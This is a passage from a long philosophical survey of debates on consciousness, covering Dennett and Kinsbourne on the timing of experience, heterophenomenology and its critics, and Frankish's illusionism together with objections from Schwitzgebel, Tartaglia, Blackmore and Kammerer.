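Critics, including William Lycan and Robert Van Gulick, accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, roughly the view that a question has no answer if nobody could ever discover it. These critics may say that a subject either was or was not briefly conscious of a still red spot, even if neither she nor any scientist will ever know which. As with Chase's coffee, the complaint is that Dennett confuses what people can discover with what is true.

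Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that they are realists about consciousness. They hold that conscious experiences are real events in the brain, with times and places, but that the nature of these events limits how precisely anyone can time them. They draw an analogy with the British Empire, which was also real. Individual officials learned of the treaty at particular times between late December 1814 and mid-January, but there was no exact moment when the Empire learned of it, because the Empire was nothing more than its people and institutions. Dennett and Kinsbourne think a person is likewise nothing more than the processes in her nervous system, so there need be no exact moment when she, rather than some part of her brain, became aware of the red spot.

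They also argue that for there to be an exact moment, some property must separate conscious events in the brain from unconscious ones. They suggest that an event might become conscious by joining a pattern of activity that temporarily dominates the cortex. If joining it for a very short time is enough, the subject was conscious of the still red spot and forgot it, as in the Orwellian explanation; otherwise, she was never conscious of it. The suggested property has no threshold, so any cut-off would be arbitrary.

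One commentator, Clark, thought researchers might still find a property that begins sharply. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that researchers would need a reason to think this property was the mark of consciousness. They expect any such reason to come from effects on memory, speech and other behaviour, and those effects are the same on both explanations.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects consciousness to show up in what the brain does. It should not persuade a radical realist, who thinks felt qualities are something beyond that and will say the reply leaves out when the feeling began. The comparison with the Empire assumes there is nothing beyond what the brain does, which is the point in dispute.

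A conservative realist can accept nearly all of the argument, because real things often have vague boundaries. But if Dennett and Kinsbourne are right about colour phi, the experience has a vague starting time, and there is also no fact about whether the subject ever experienced a still red spot. A realist who accepts this has to give up the thought that every felt quality is either definitely present or definitely absent, but does not have to deny that there are felt qualities. Similarly, Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, thinks that reports like these show that sensory appearances are indeterminate on a small scale, and that Dennett is wrong to conclude that how things seem is just a matter of what people judge.

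### Experiences or beliefs about them

Joseph Levine objected in 1994 that a theory of consciousness must answer to conscious experiences themselves and not only to what people judge about them. Dennett responded with a ladder of four things that an investigator might treat as data:

1. conscious experiences themselves
2. beliefs about those experiences
3. verbal judgements that express the beliefs
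4. utterances

Investigators start with utterances, interpret them as judgements, and work back to beliefs. Levine wants them to go one step further, to the experiences themselves, but Dennett argues that this would gain them nothing. If a person has experiences that she does not believe she has, they are as hidden from her as from everybody else, so she cannot offer them as data. If she believes she has experiences that she does not have, scientists need to explain the belief, because there is no experience to explain.

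Levine cares most about the ordinary case, in which a woman has a pain and believes she has it. He can say that the pain is the main thing to explain, and that her belief is only how other people find out about it. Dennett answers that nobody can tell which beliefs are true before there is a theory, so science should not begin by assuming that hers is. Levine can accept this rule for the researchers studying her, but the woman herself may think she has more to go on than a belief. Whether people can be certain of their own experiences is a further dispute.

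Alvin Goldman argued in 1997 that Dennett had misdescribed what scientists do, because researchers are not agnostic but rely heavily on subjects' beliefs about their conscious experience. Dennett replied by citing experiments on mental rotation. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether they were views of the same object. People said they rotated one of the drawings in their mind's eye. Their response times increased steadily with the angle between the drawings, corresponding to about 60 degrees per second. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn and others proposed different explanations for this pattern. Dennett says that if psychologists had simply believed their subjects, nobody would have needed the experiment.

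The example shows that psychologists do not take people's word for how their minds work, but not that they doubt whether their subjects have conscious experiences. Dennett's reply to Goldman also applies here, since he says that heterophenomenologists do rely on subjects about how things seem to them. The disagreement is ultimately about whether "it seems to her that the image is turning" reports an experience or only a belief.

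Chalmers and Velmans defend an alternative that Velmans calls critical phenomenology. On this approach, scientists take a report as a fallible guide to the subject's experience unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. Dennett challenged them to describe an experiment that critical phenomenology would allow and heterophenomenology would not. Chalmers conceded that both approaches allow the same experiments, but said they lead to different interpretations. He thinks psychologists are asking about experience itself when they argue about whether verbal reports or some other measure is the best sign of conscious perception. He thought Dennett would find little content in that debate.

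Dennett denied this and gave the example of masked priming. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen and immediately covers it with a pattern. People say they saw no word, yet they are more likely to complete "fri" as "frigid" if the word was "cold" and as "fright" if it was "scared". They may have seen the word consciously and instantly forgotten it, or they may have processed it unconsciously. Dennett says heterophenomenology is initially neutral between these explanations, but scientists could later find reasons to prefer one. If, in all other circumstances, people could pick up the relevant feature only when they were conscious of it, that would be a fairly good reason to think they had been conscious of it here too. They would then learn from scientists whether they had been conscious of the word.

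Dennett's 2003 position on masked priming is more cautious than that of *Time and the Observer*. In that paper, Dennett and Kinsbourne discussed a closely related effect, in which people fail to report a disc if a ring appears around the same place straight afterwards, and concluded that the two accounts of it differed only in words. In 2003 Dennett allowed that scientists might settle such a question, or might find good reasons to call it badly posed. The more cautious position is easier to defend, but it weakens the lesson of colour phi. If a good theory could decide between the two accounts of masked priming, it might also decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts of colour phi.

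### Trying it on oneself

Velmans turned Dennett's challenge around and asked him to name an experiment that does not follow critical phenomenology. He also argued that heterophenomenology leaves out something scientists often do, which is try experiments on themselves. For example, someone who studies masking first checks whether the mask hides the word from her. Dennett accepts that scientists do this and thinks it is sensible. But he calls research in which the experimenter is the only subject "lone-wolf autophenomenology", and says it is not science until the experimenter repeats it with other people.

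Velmans's own history of psychology contains an awkward case for this rule. Watson had claimed that thinking is just tiny movements of the speech muscles. In 1947 a researcher named Smith tested this by having himself completely paralysed with curare, and reported afterwards that he had been able to think and remember normally. Velmans takes this one man's report about himself to have refuted Watson's theory. Dennett could say that everyone who read the report was treating Smith as a subject. But in his reply to a set of papers on heterophenomenology, published in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2007, Dennett wrote that people can apply the method to themselves. If they can, the method doesn't differ much from careful introspection followed by publication.

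Velmans also asked why, if the felt quality of pain is only a false belief, medical researchers published over 148,000 papers on pain and its relief between 1966 and 1998, and how aspirin could remove such a belief. Dennett can reply that aspirin acts on the bodily condition that causes the belief, the distress and the wish for the pain to stop. Velmans's stronger point is that doctors still measure pain by asking patients to rate it, and that nobody had found a valid physiological measure by 2005. This supports trusting patients, but a heterophenomenologist can use the same rating scales.

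In *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, Gualtiero Piccinini argues that how far researchers trust a subject's report, and what they infer from it, should depend on all their evidence, including her other behaviour and the state of her brain. On this view, a report is like a reading from an instrument whose reliability can vary. Dennett thought that Piccinini's earlier work along these lines had described heterophenomenology accurately while claiming to oppose it.

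### Whether the method is neutral

Dennett describes heterophenomenology as "the beginning of a science of consciousness, not the end". He says it leaves open a wide range of theories, and that some people dislike it because his own austere theory is among them. But he says that the catalogue of beliefs, together with data about the brain and the surroundings, leaves out no subjective phenomena of consciousness. Velmans replies that this is true only if there are no felt qualities to leave out.

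A dualist can begin with what people say and believe about their experience, and postpone the question of whether they are right, but cannot accept that the resulting catalogue is complete. On the dualist's view, it lists beliefs about felt qualities and omits the qualities themselves.

Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, traces this tension to Dennett's combining neutrality with a second principle, that we should not suppose that more things exist than we need to. Accepting that people have beliefs while staying neutral about whether they have experiences is very different from accepting the beliefs and denying the experiences. Dennett would say that beliefs are a modest commitment, since every social scientist needs them. He thinks ascribing a belief to someone is like stating the horsepower of an engine, which does not imply that there are horses in it. That may justify starting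 with beliefs, but it does not show that there is nothing else.

Zahavi also doubts that the final step is a fair test. The anthropologists know what it would take for a man to fit the description of Feenoman. It is much less clear what a brain process would have to be like to fit someone's description of how yellow looks. If the process has to be yellow, people's beliefs about their experience will be false. If it only has to play the right causal role, a functionalist will count the beliefs as true, while a radical realist will say that the process matches the wrong part of the description.

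The comparison with novels also causes a problem. Hutto (1995), in *Consciousness Demystified*, reads Dennett as holding that conscious experience consists only of what people report, judge and believe about it. Novelists cannot be wrong about their own characters. In *Dennett on Fictions about Consciousness* (2006), Eric Schwitzgebel pointed out that people's reports cannot be mistaken either if there are no facts beneath them, yet Dennett often says that they are mistaken. Dennett answered that a description can be more or less apt even when it is not literally true. He imagined cavemen brought into the twenty-first century and asked to describe what they see. He also returned to an old example in which a shaman says that demons inhabit a patient and doctors find bacteria. He thought it partly a matter of choice whether to say that the shaman was right after all. On Dennett's view, then,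 the accuracy of reports depends on facts about the brain, and how well they match those facts is sometimes a judgement call.

Dennett's challenge to name a kind of data that heterophenomenology cannot reach is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter can record any proposed example as something the person believes in. A zombie would make the same sounds as its human duplicate, so the experimenter would compile the same catalogue of beliefs for both. Anyone who finds zombies conceivable will say that the catalogue omits the one respect in which the two differ. Dennett holds that there is no such respect, but the catalogue would be the same even if he were wrong.

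## What illusionists deny and what they keep

A woman looks at a ripe tomato and says that it looks vividly red to her. Heterophenomenologists leave open whether her experience has the felt quality she thinks it has. Illusionists say that it does not, but they do not deny that she has an experience. Frankish uses "experience" for the mental states that the senses directly produce, and defines those states by their causal role, so calling them experiences leaves open whether they have felt qualities. He also allows that phenomenal redness may exist as an abstract property, as being a unicorn perhaps does, but he claims that nothing in our world has it.

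### Strong and weak illusionism

The woman's brain responds differently to the tomato than to a lime, and introspection detects the difference. Frankish calls what it detects a "quasi-phenomenal property", meaning a physical property that has no felt quality but that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever physical property typically makes people represent their experience as phenomenally red. The brain states that have it might have little else in common.

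Strong illusionists hold that introspection detects only quasi-phenomenal properties. On their view, the woman's brain state has quasi-phenomenal redness, which she mistakes for phenomenal redness. Weak illusionists think that the property is phenomenal redness and that she is wrong only about some of its features. Both groups say that introspection misrepresents a physical property, but they disagree about whether that property is a felt quality.

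Frankish doubts that weak illusionists can keep their view distinct from strong illusionism. If a performer can only make an audience think he bends spoons with his mind, we would not conclude that psychokinesis is real but slightly different from what people imagined. Similarly, if an experience merely has some property that makes people think it has a felt quality, it is misleading to say that felt qualities are real. Weak illusionists therefore need a notion of felt redness that is stronger than quasi-phenomenal redness but still modest enough for science to explain.

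### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Frankish (2012) argued in *Quining diet qualia* that there is no distinct notion of diet qualia. His terms come from soft drinks. Classic qualia are the full-strength kind, which are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. Diet qualia, which many physicalists say they believe in, are the way an experience feels, which may or may not be intrinsic, ineffable or private. Zero qualia are the properties that dispose people to judge that their experiences have classic qualia, and are the same as quasi-phenomenal properties.

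Frankish objects to using diet qualia as a neutral starting point, where all sides agree that seeing a tomato feels like something and then argue about what the feeling is. We can see why by removing the problematic features of classic phenomenal redness one at a time. If it is not private, other people can in principle examine it. If it is not ineffable, a long enough description can capture it. If it is not intrinsic, its character consists in its relations to other things, such as its similarity to orange and the reactions it produces. What is left is a zero quale, a public, describable, relational property that makes the person seeing the tomato judge that she has something private, indescribable and intrinsic. A physicalist who insists that there is also a feel has to say what it is, and Frankish cannot see what it could be except the private, ineffable, intrinsic quality just removed.

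The physicalist might answer that diet qualia *seem* private, ineffable and intrinsic without being so. Frankish replies that this depends on what "seem" means. If it means that people are inclined to judge that they have such qualities, diet qualia are zero qualia again. If it means something more, the physicalist has brought back the feel without saying what it is.

A realist might look for the difference in an unusual case, such as a drug that makes people swear they are seeing vivid red while their visual systems are idle. These people make the judgement, but it is natural to doubt that they have the feel. The example does not help the realist much, because illusionists can also separate the judgement from quasi-phenomenal redness. They define quasi-phenomenal redness as the property that *typically* causes the judgement, and the drug is not the typical cause.

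A better reply is that a physical property can be intrinsic. The structure of a brain state is intrinsic to it, but also public and describable. A physicalist could identify felt redness with that structure without giving up intrinsicality. Illusionists will ask what makes this structure a *feel*, when the brain has countless others that nobody would call feels. If the answer is that it causes a person to judge that she has a feel, the structure is a zero quale. The physicalist can refuse to answer, and say that people know what a feel is from examples and need no definition. So illusionists can use the argument to challenge physicalists to produce a middle notion, but it does not prove that there cannot be one, and Frankish himself says only that he doubts there can be.

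Frankish supports the challenge by arguing that many physicalist theories of phenomenal consciousness are illusionist without their supporters noticing. According to higher-order perception theory, for instance, an experience is phenomenally conscious when the brain perceives it by a sort of inner sense. He finds it plausible that creatures with such a sense would judge that their experiences had an intrinsic quality. But this would explain only the judgement, not the quality itself.

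Frankish's exchange with the philosopher Tom Clark shows how hard it is to defend diet qualia as a middle ground. In *Are Feels Real?*, Clark (2022) argued that a quality is just an experience's distinctive, unanalysable character, whatever its nature turns out to be. He wanted to explain such qualities as contents of the brain's representations, without taking a position on whether they are physical. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish predicts that any physicalist account of these qualities will end up describing how the brain monitors itself, and will then be nearly indistinguishable from illusionism. Clark replies that nobody else can ever feel his pain, because the qualities of experience are private by nature. This keeps them distinct from zero qualia, but only by restoring privacy, which diet qualia were meant to do without.

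In *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, Manzotti and Perconti (2026) propose setting aside the classical concept of qualia, partly because they think qualia duplicate properties that we already attribute to things in the world. They accept that experiences occur and differ qualitatively. Frankish would ask whether "qualitatively" here means anything more than that people sort, judge and react to those experiences differently.

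### Pain, colour and introspection

Frankish uses "consciousness" in what he calls an inclusive sense, to refer to the states that philosophers describe as phenomenal, whether or not they have phenomenal properties. In this sense, he and the realists agree that the woman is conscious of the tomato.

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, compares the illusionist to Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but not that people had seizures. Biologists who rejected a vital force likewise did not deny that organisms were alive. Frankish accepts the bodily and mental reactions to harm that make up a pain, and denies only that there is a simple awfulness distinct from them. The comparison works only if illusionists and realists are talking about the same thing. People who disagreed about epilepsy could point to the same fits, and Frankish thinks that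 people who disagree about pain can point to the same injured, whimpering dog. Many realists will say that the awfulness is the pain itself, not a theory about it, and whether illusionists have changed the subject is itself disputed.

Tomatoes are still red on this view. In the exchange with Clark, Frankish identifies colours with physical properties of surfaces and light sources, and denies that there is also a purely qualitative form of colour. He compares qualitative colour to the apparent motion of a printed spiral that seems to turn when someone looks at it, though nothing is turning on the page or in the viewer's head.

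Illusionists also accept that introspection is a fair guide to which state a person is in, but not to the nature of that state. People can tell when they are in pain, and can usually tell one pain from another. Frankish (2016) points out in *Not Disillusioned* that someone who judges that she is seeing a red postbox may be right, even though she would be wrong to add that her experience has a reddish feel.

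Illusionists can even keep a kind of subjectivity. By 2024 Frankish had come to think that he was mainly denying *irreducible* subjectivity, meaning features of experience that only the subject could ever know. Each animal still has its own point of view, because its senses pick out different features of the world and it reacts to them in its own way. A scientist could in principle discover all of this from outside.

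### Lear's anguish

If nothing has felt qualities, people who talk about how things feel must be talking about something else, or about nothing. One option is to redefine the words. When scientists found that colours depend on the mind, they took colours to be whatever properties cause our colour sensations, rather than concluding that objects were colourless. "Phenomenal redness" could likewise become a name for quasi-phenomenal redness. Frankish thinks this would cause confusion, because the term is so closely tied to dualism, and that scientists might do better to drop the term.

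He makes a different proposal for everyday talk. Suppose Lucy has seen *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish in the last scenes was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional agony, since there was no real anguish on stage and the actor's words and gestures were not heart-breaking in themselves. She has made no mistake, because responding to that fictional agony is the point of going to the play. He thinks we should understand talk about how a toothache feels in the same way, except that most people are like naive theatregoers who take the action for real.

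The comparison holds only for how people talk, because someone with toothache, unlike Lear, needs help. An illusionist can say that the distress is as real as the actor's gestures and that only its simple awful quality is fictional, but the comparison is still awkward because an actor's gestures do not hurt.

Frankish later described everyday talk in more realist terms. In his 2024 article, he says that when people describe what an experience is like, they track something important, the significance a stimulus has for them, as shown in all their reactions to it. The two accounts are compatible if people use a fiction to track their reactions. Clark thinks illusionists should admit to the fiction and stop calling feelings real, because a feeling is private and the reactions are open to inspection. Frankish replies that looking for the feeling apart from the reactions is like looking for a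 university apart from its buildings.

Philosophers often use the phrase "what it is like" to mean that experiences have felt qualities, but Frankish gives it a functional reading. On this reading, experiences are like something for a creature if its introspective mechanisms give it a certain kind of information about them. Objects in the world are like something for the creature in the same way, because it represents them. These representations need not be accurate, and Frankish thinks that introspective representations of experience are not.

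The philosopher Katalin Balog objected that this is an implausible account of what the phrase means and amounts to a form of realism. Frankish replied that he was not analysing the phrase's present meaning. He thinks that people who understood introspection in detail might come to think of their inner lives in functional terms, but that this would not show that felt qualities had been real all along, just as learning how a conjuror deceives an audience does not show that the magic was real.

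### Are we zombies?

If nobody has phenomenal consciousness, people are no different from the zombies in Chalmers's argument. Frankish accepts that illusionists must say we are zombies in this technical sense.

Philosophers usually add to the definition of a zombie that it has no inner life. Chalmers writes that there is nothing it is like to be a zombie, and that "all is dark inside". Illusionists deny that this describes us. They say that to have an inner life is to be aware of one's own states in the way that makes them seem to have felt qualities. On this view, a zombie has the same inner life as its human twin because it has the same introspective mechanisms, and there is something it is like to be one in the functional sense. Frankish thinks that people who imagine a zombie as dark inside break the rules of the thought experiment, because they are imagining a creature that cannot introspect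 as we do.

A natural objection is that a creature could represent itself as having felt qualities and still have no inner life. A computer might store the sentence "I am in terrible pain" and feel nothing. Frankish replies that illusionists can explain an inner life by appealing to a huge array of sensory states, the thoughts, motives and emotions that these states set off, and the person's access to it all, rather than to just a few beliefs. He holds that someone who knew the full account could not clearly imagine a creature that fit it but lacked an inner life like ours.

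Nobody knows the whole story, so this is a prediction, and Frankish admits that it is easy to make. Realists predict the opposite, that the complete story would leave the darkness as easy to imagine as it is now.

### Outward-looking and non-physicalist versions

Frankish describes the illusion as a mistake people make about their own minds. But someone looking at a tomato seems to find redness on the tomato, not in her mind. Philosophers who call experience "transparent" say that people only ever find such qualities in the things they perceive. A toothache, for example, seems to be in the tooth. An illusionist can accept this and hold that vision represents tomatoes as having, besides their physical colour, a phenomenal colour that they lack. Richard Hall defended a view of this kind in 2007. Frankish treats it as a variant of his own view that locates the illusory quality in the world instead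 of the mind. He thinks both mistakes may occur together, if people misrepresent their own reactions and then project the result onto the world.

The philosopher James Tartaglia departs further, accepting illusionism but rejecting physicalism. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, he agrees with Frankish that physicalists must give up felt qualities. People understand phenomenal redness as private, in contrast to the redness of a flower, which is there for everyone. So if the physical description of a brain state is right, describing the same state as a private array of colour must be badly wrong.

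But Tartaglia thinks that physicalists who accept this undermine their own position. Suppose someone closes his eyes and seems to see a patch of red. According to the physicalist illusionist, he is inclined to judge that there is a red patch, although there is none anywhere. His inclination has a cause, but no evidence supports it. Yet physicists relied on experience to build their picture of the world. If experience is this misleading, they are like Egyptologists who discover that a book central to their subject for a thousand years is completely unreliable. Tartaglia concludes that there must be an independent reality behind experience, which goes beyond the physical world as the physical world goes beyond a dream. He does not think this reality is mental, or that we can say anything substantive about it.

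Frankish answers that only the felt aspect of experience is illusory. Evolution gave people senses that track surfaces and objects fairly well, and a physicist can read an instrument correctly while being wrong about how the reading feels. This seems enough to protect physics. Tartaglia argues that we are aware of our experiences only through what realists call their felt aspect, so illusionists cannot discard it and trust the rest. This assumes that there is no functional way of being aware of an experience, but illusionists think there is.

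Illusionism need not come from modern science. The philosopher Jay Garfield has found a similar position in the Buddhist thinker Vasubandhu, who thought it a mistake to divide experience into subjective and objective sides. Frankish cites this against critics who think only a worship of science could lead anyone to deny felt qualities.

### The grand illusion and Blackmore's delusions

The similarly named "grand illusion" thesis makes a different claim. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that the visual world is a grand illusion because people see far less detail at any moment than they think they do. The main evidence is change blindness. People find detail wherever they look, so they conclude that it was all in their minds at once, when they were actually relying on being able to look again.

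The grand illusion is a claim about how much experience people have, while illusionism is a claim about what experience is. Someone could believe that we see only a few things at a time and that each has a real felt quality, and an illusionist could believe that vision is as rich as it seems. Frankish thinks the grand illusion still gives illusionists some help, because it shows that people can be deceived about their own conscious experience. That help is limited, because overestimating how much phenomenal experience we have does not show that we may have none.

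The psychologist Susan Blackmore extends the idea from space to time. Anyone who asks "Am I conscious now?" will answer yes every time, but this doesn't show that they were conscious in between. In *Delusions of consciousness*, Blackmore (2016) compares asking the question to opening a fridge door to find out whether the light is always on.

Blackmore describes climbing a steep hill with uneven steps and noticing the rhythm of her feet. She asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment earlier, and remembered the crunch of the ground and her heavy breathing. Then she remembered that two steps back she had looked at her watch and decided she was on time. The memory was clear, but she could not say whether she had done this consciously. Blackmore thinks that question has no answer. On her view, many processes run in parallel, none of them conscious or unconscious in itself, and people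 attribute consciousness to some of them when they stop to ask. This resembles Dennett's multiple drafts, and she draws a similar conclusion about brain research. She thinks scientists can find what goes on in the brain when someone sees a face, but not an extra process that makes the seeing conscious.

Blackmore calls her position delusionism because she is interested in mistakes of theory, such as the beliefs that there is a continuous stream of consciousness and an inner self watching it. She does not count the cold in her fingers or the sound of birdsong among the delusions. She also doubts that any illusionist has yet disposed of the hard problem.

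Frankish accepts that there is no continuous stream of phenomenal consciousness, since he thinks there is no phenomenal consciousness at all. But he doubts that Blackmore can deny the stream while accepting that there are moments of phenomenal consciousness. If there are such moments, and phenomenal consciousness is physical, then some physical property must make those moments conscious. Scientists could in principle check whether a person's brain has this property at other times, and so find out whether there is a stream. If Blackmore thinks that nobody could ever check, she should conclude that there is no such property and accept illusionism.

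### Why not "eliminativism"?

Illusionists are eliminativists about phenomenal properties in the sense that they think nothing has them. Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, calls the view "conservative eliminativism", which is accurate but incomplete. Frankish prefers to avoid the word "eliminativism" because readers who know the Churchlands' work may expect a general attack on beliefs and desires, which most illusionists need for their explanations. The word also suggests a mistaken theory that people could simply drop, whereas an illusion persists. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and Frankish expects convinced illusionists to remain strongly inclined to think that their pains have a felt quality.

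The name "illusionism" has also drawn objections. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whose theory of consciousness is close to Frankish's view, complained that it makes consciousness sound like nothing at all, and called consciousness "a useful caricature of something real and mechanistic". Nicholas Humphrey, a psychologist who had once defended an openly illusionist theory, thought the name was bad politics and now prefers "surrealism". In reply, Frankish distinguished two things that "illusion" had covered. The first is the simplified picture the brain forms of its own activity. He agrees that "caricature" may suit this better, since a distorted picture can be just what the brain needs. The second is the judgement, based on that picture, that we are directly aware of simple inner qualities. He still calls this an illusion because he thinks it is false.

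## Whether the thing denied is the thing people mean

Frankish challenged physicalists who believe in felt qualities to say what such a quality is, once they stop claiming that it is private, ineffable and intrinsic. They can point to examples instead of defining it, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does. He thinks illusionists have refuted an overblown notion of consciousness but not the ordinary one.

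### Definition by example

Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), first explains why more familiar kinds of definition fail. Defining phenomenal consciousness in terms of simpler ideas, as one can with "rectangle", begs the question against people who reject that analysis. We also can't define it by what it does, as we define a heart as the organ that pumps blood, because philosophers disagree about what it does, if anything. A synonym such as "qualia" is open to Frankish's challenge again.

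Examples can often convey a concept that is hard to define. If you tell someone that furniture includes tables, chairs and lamps but not doors, sinks or toys, she will probably count a dresser as furniture but not a ballpoint pen. Schwitzgebel offers a similar list for consciousness. It includes the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the pain of a headache, a mental image of the Eiffel Tower, "Happy Birthday" sung in your head, the sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and the dread of a monster in a dream. It excludes the growth of your fingernails and the release of growth hormone in your brain, as well as some mental things, such as your readiness to say "twenty-four" if asked for six times four, or a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45.

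Phenomenal consciousness is then the most obvious feature, in everyday psychological terms, that the things on the list share and the excluded things lack. Schwitzgebel describes it as "the thing that kind of smacks you in the face". He asks readers not to be too clever, since being conscious *and* within thirty miles of the Earth's surface also fits the examples, but nobody would naturally think of that. He compares the exercise to teaching the word "pink" to someone whose language has no such word. You show her pink pens and shirts, with some medium reds and pale blues for contrast, and she learns the word without a theory of colour.

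He assumes that the examples all fit one obvious category. He doesn't assume that experiences are simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private, directly apprehended or non-physical, and his best guess is that none of these is true of experience in general.

One of his excluded cases is less obvious than he intends, though his definition would still work without it. He says that if an experimenter flashes a display for a few milliseconds and quickly masks it, the viewer has no visual experience of it. But Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that, for a similar display, there is no real difference between never seeing it consciously and seeing it consciously but forgetting it at once.

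Schwitzgebel's "wonderfulness condition" also requires that a definition leave people room to wonder, at least for a while, how consciousness could arise from matter. In the same way, someone can wonder whether the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis until they work out that it cannot, because the right-hand side equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1.

He uses this condition to reject defining consciousness as quasi-phenomenality, which is whatever disposes people to judge that they have felt qualities. A snail presumably makes no judgements about its experiences, yet one can wonder whether it feels anything when a finger touches its eyestalk. If "conscious" meant "disposed to make such judgements", the answer would obviously be no.

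### Ghosts, heroes and the Earth

In *Inflate and Explode*, Schwitzgebel (2020) describes the mistake he thinks illusionists make. They assume that anything of a certain type must have some property, argue that nothing has that property, and conclude that nothing of that type exists. This can be a good way to argue. Ghosts must be immaterial, so if nothing is immaterial, there are no ghosts. But someone who argues that there are no real heroes, because real heroes must be morally flawless and nobody is, has only refuted an inflated idea of a hero.

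According to Schwitzgebel, Feyerabend made this mistake by requiring minds to be immaterial, Dennett by requiring qualia to be ineffable and irreducible to mental mechanisms, and Frankish by requiring phenomenal properties to be private, ineffable or irreducible.

Schwitzgebel partly blames believers in consciousness, because they tend to say that experience undeniably exists while also making doubtful claims about its nature. Nagel, for example, held both that there is something it is like to be a person and that objective science cannot fully capture it. But philosophers who use the phrase "what it is like" have never generally accepted the second claim, so it is not part of what the phrase means. He admits that "qualia" is a harder case.

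Schwitzgebel conjectures that most realists would still believe in consciousness if an argument forced them to give up the doubtful claims about it. He thinks consciousness is like the Earth. A sixteenth-century astronomer who thought that the Earth was by definition the motionless centre of the universe would have been wrong to conclude from Copernicus's work that there was no Earth. By contrast, witches had magical powers by definition on some medieval conceptions, so anyone who discovered that there was no magic should have concluded that there were no witches.

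Schwitzgebel's charge is not entirely fair to Frankish, who lets realists drop the doubtful features in his argument about diet qualia and then asks them what is left. Schwitzgebel answers that it is whatever the examples share, so the two have to settle what the examples share.

Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness*, an opinion piece from the Institute of Art and Ideas, borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's term "looking-glassing" for the habit of changing what "consciousness" means to suit the occasion. On this view, illusionists mean felt experience when they say consciousness is not real, and something else when critics object. Frankish does use the word in more than one way, but he says so openly.

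### Why Frankish accepts the definition

Martine Nida-Rümelin also defends realism by pointing to examples. As Frankish reports her view, people, rather than their experiences, have the relevant properties, which she calls experiential properties. We fix what the term refers to by pointing to clear cases, such as suffering pain, feeling sad or being visually presented with blueness, and picking out the feature they all share. Phrases like "what it is like" may help people find that feature, but they are not part of the definition, and a later theory may discard them. She argues that illusionists must say either that the cases have no such feature in common or that nobody ever suffers pain or feels sad, and that neither option is attractive. She also argues separately that our awareness of these properties is too direct to be mistaken.

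Frankish gives Schwitzgebel and Nida-Rümelin much the same reply. He agrees that something is going on when people are in pain, that they can recognise such states by introspection, and that these states share a feature. He says the feature is, roughly, having introspective representations and dispositions that create the illusion of being acquainted with an intrinsic quality. Since both philosophers let the examples determine what the term refers to, neither can rule this out in advance. Frankish thinks Schwitzgebel has usefully identified what theories of consciousness should explain, without favouring any of them. But an illusionist can accept Schwitzgebel's definition, so it cannot state the realism that illusionists reject.

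He is unsure about one of Nida-Rümelin's examples, "being visually presented with blueness", though he accepts "seeing a blue colour". He doesn't explain why, but the first phrase could easily suggest that the person is presented with some blueness in the mind.

Schwitzgebel had said that quasi-phenomenality was not the feature he meant. But his snail example shows only that the two ideas differ, and different ideas can pick out the same feature. People once wondered whether lightning was electrical, and it was. Schwitzgebel's own standard allows the wonder to be temporary, so the feature Frankish proposes could still be the one Schwitzgebel meant.

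Frankish's reply has a drawback. If the examples fix the meaning, then "phenomenal consciousness exists" is true as Schwitzgebel uses it, which is all he wanted to prove. Schwitzgebel later complained that it was still unclear why his definition was not "substantive", Frankish's word for a concept strong enough to conflict with illusionism. A realist may object that, by this standard, no realism compatible with illusionism could ever count as substantive. But realists say they disagree with illusionists, so Frankish is entitled to ask what they disagree about.

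He thinks the substantive concept comes from what he calls the phenomenality language game. In it, people attend to the smell of coffee, ask where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, hear that colours are really "in" us, and add theoretical claims, for example that felt qualities are private. The philosopher Pete Mandik doubts that these practices give the word "phenomenal" any clear content to affirm or deny.

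Jesse Prinz, who thinks felt qualities are physical, argues that people learn words for experiences from examples, so if the examples turn out to be brain states, the words refer to those brain states and realism is true. Frankish replies that a word learned from examples may also carry a description, perhaps one that people added later. A child might learn "possessed" by watching adults point at people having seizures. The seizures are real, but the adults also mean that a spirit has entered the body. Once they stop believing this, it would be misleading to go on calling anyone possessed. Prinz's argument therefore depends on whether "phenomenal" is more like "possessed" or more like "the Earth", a term people kept after giving up false beliefs about the planet.

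### Kammerer's way through the strait

François Kammerer thinks illusionists should not give in so easily. His *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* (2025) compares the strong illusionist to Ulysses, sailing between Charybdis and Scylla. If illusionists give phenomenal consciousness a loaded definition (Charybdis), no physicalist could easily accept that it exists. This makes illusionism attractive, but they may be attacking a straw man. If they define it innocently (Scylla), denying that it exists seems unattractive.

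Kammerer advises illusionists to accept the innocent definition and still deny that there is any such thing. He argues that the concept people get from such definitions is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded". The definition contains nothing a physicalist would object to, but the concept people get from it is still a problem for physicalism. Because realists have this concept in mind, illusionists who deny that anything fits it are not attacking a straw man.

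Kammerer (2026), in *House of Mirrors*, introduces his subject with seeing a red spot, feeling back pain and imagining the sound of a harp, which all seem to feel like something "in a distinctive sense of 'feel'". He then argues that phenomenal consciousness is not real. Closer To Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism* quotes him as saying that, for strong illusionists, phenomenal states such as phenomenal experiences of pain "are not to be found anywhere in reality". His position is bolder than Frankish's, because Frankish says that such examples pick out something real, which realists misunderstand, while Kammerer says that they lead people to a concept that fits nothing.

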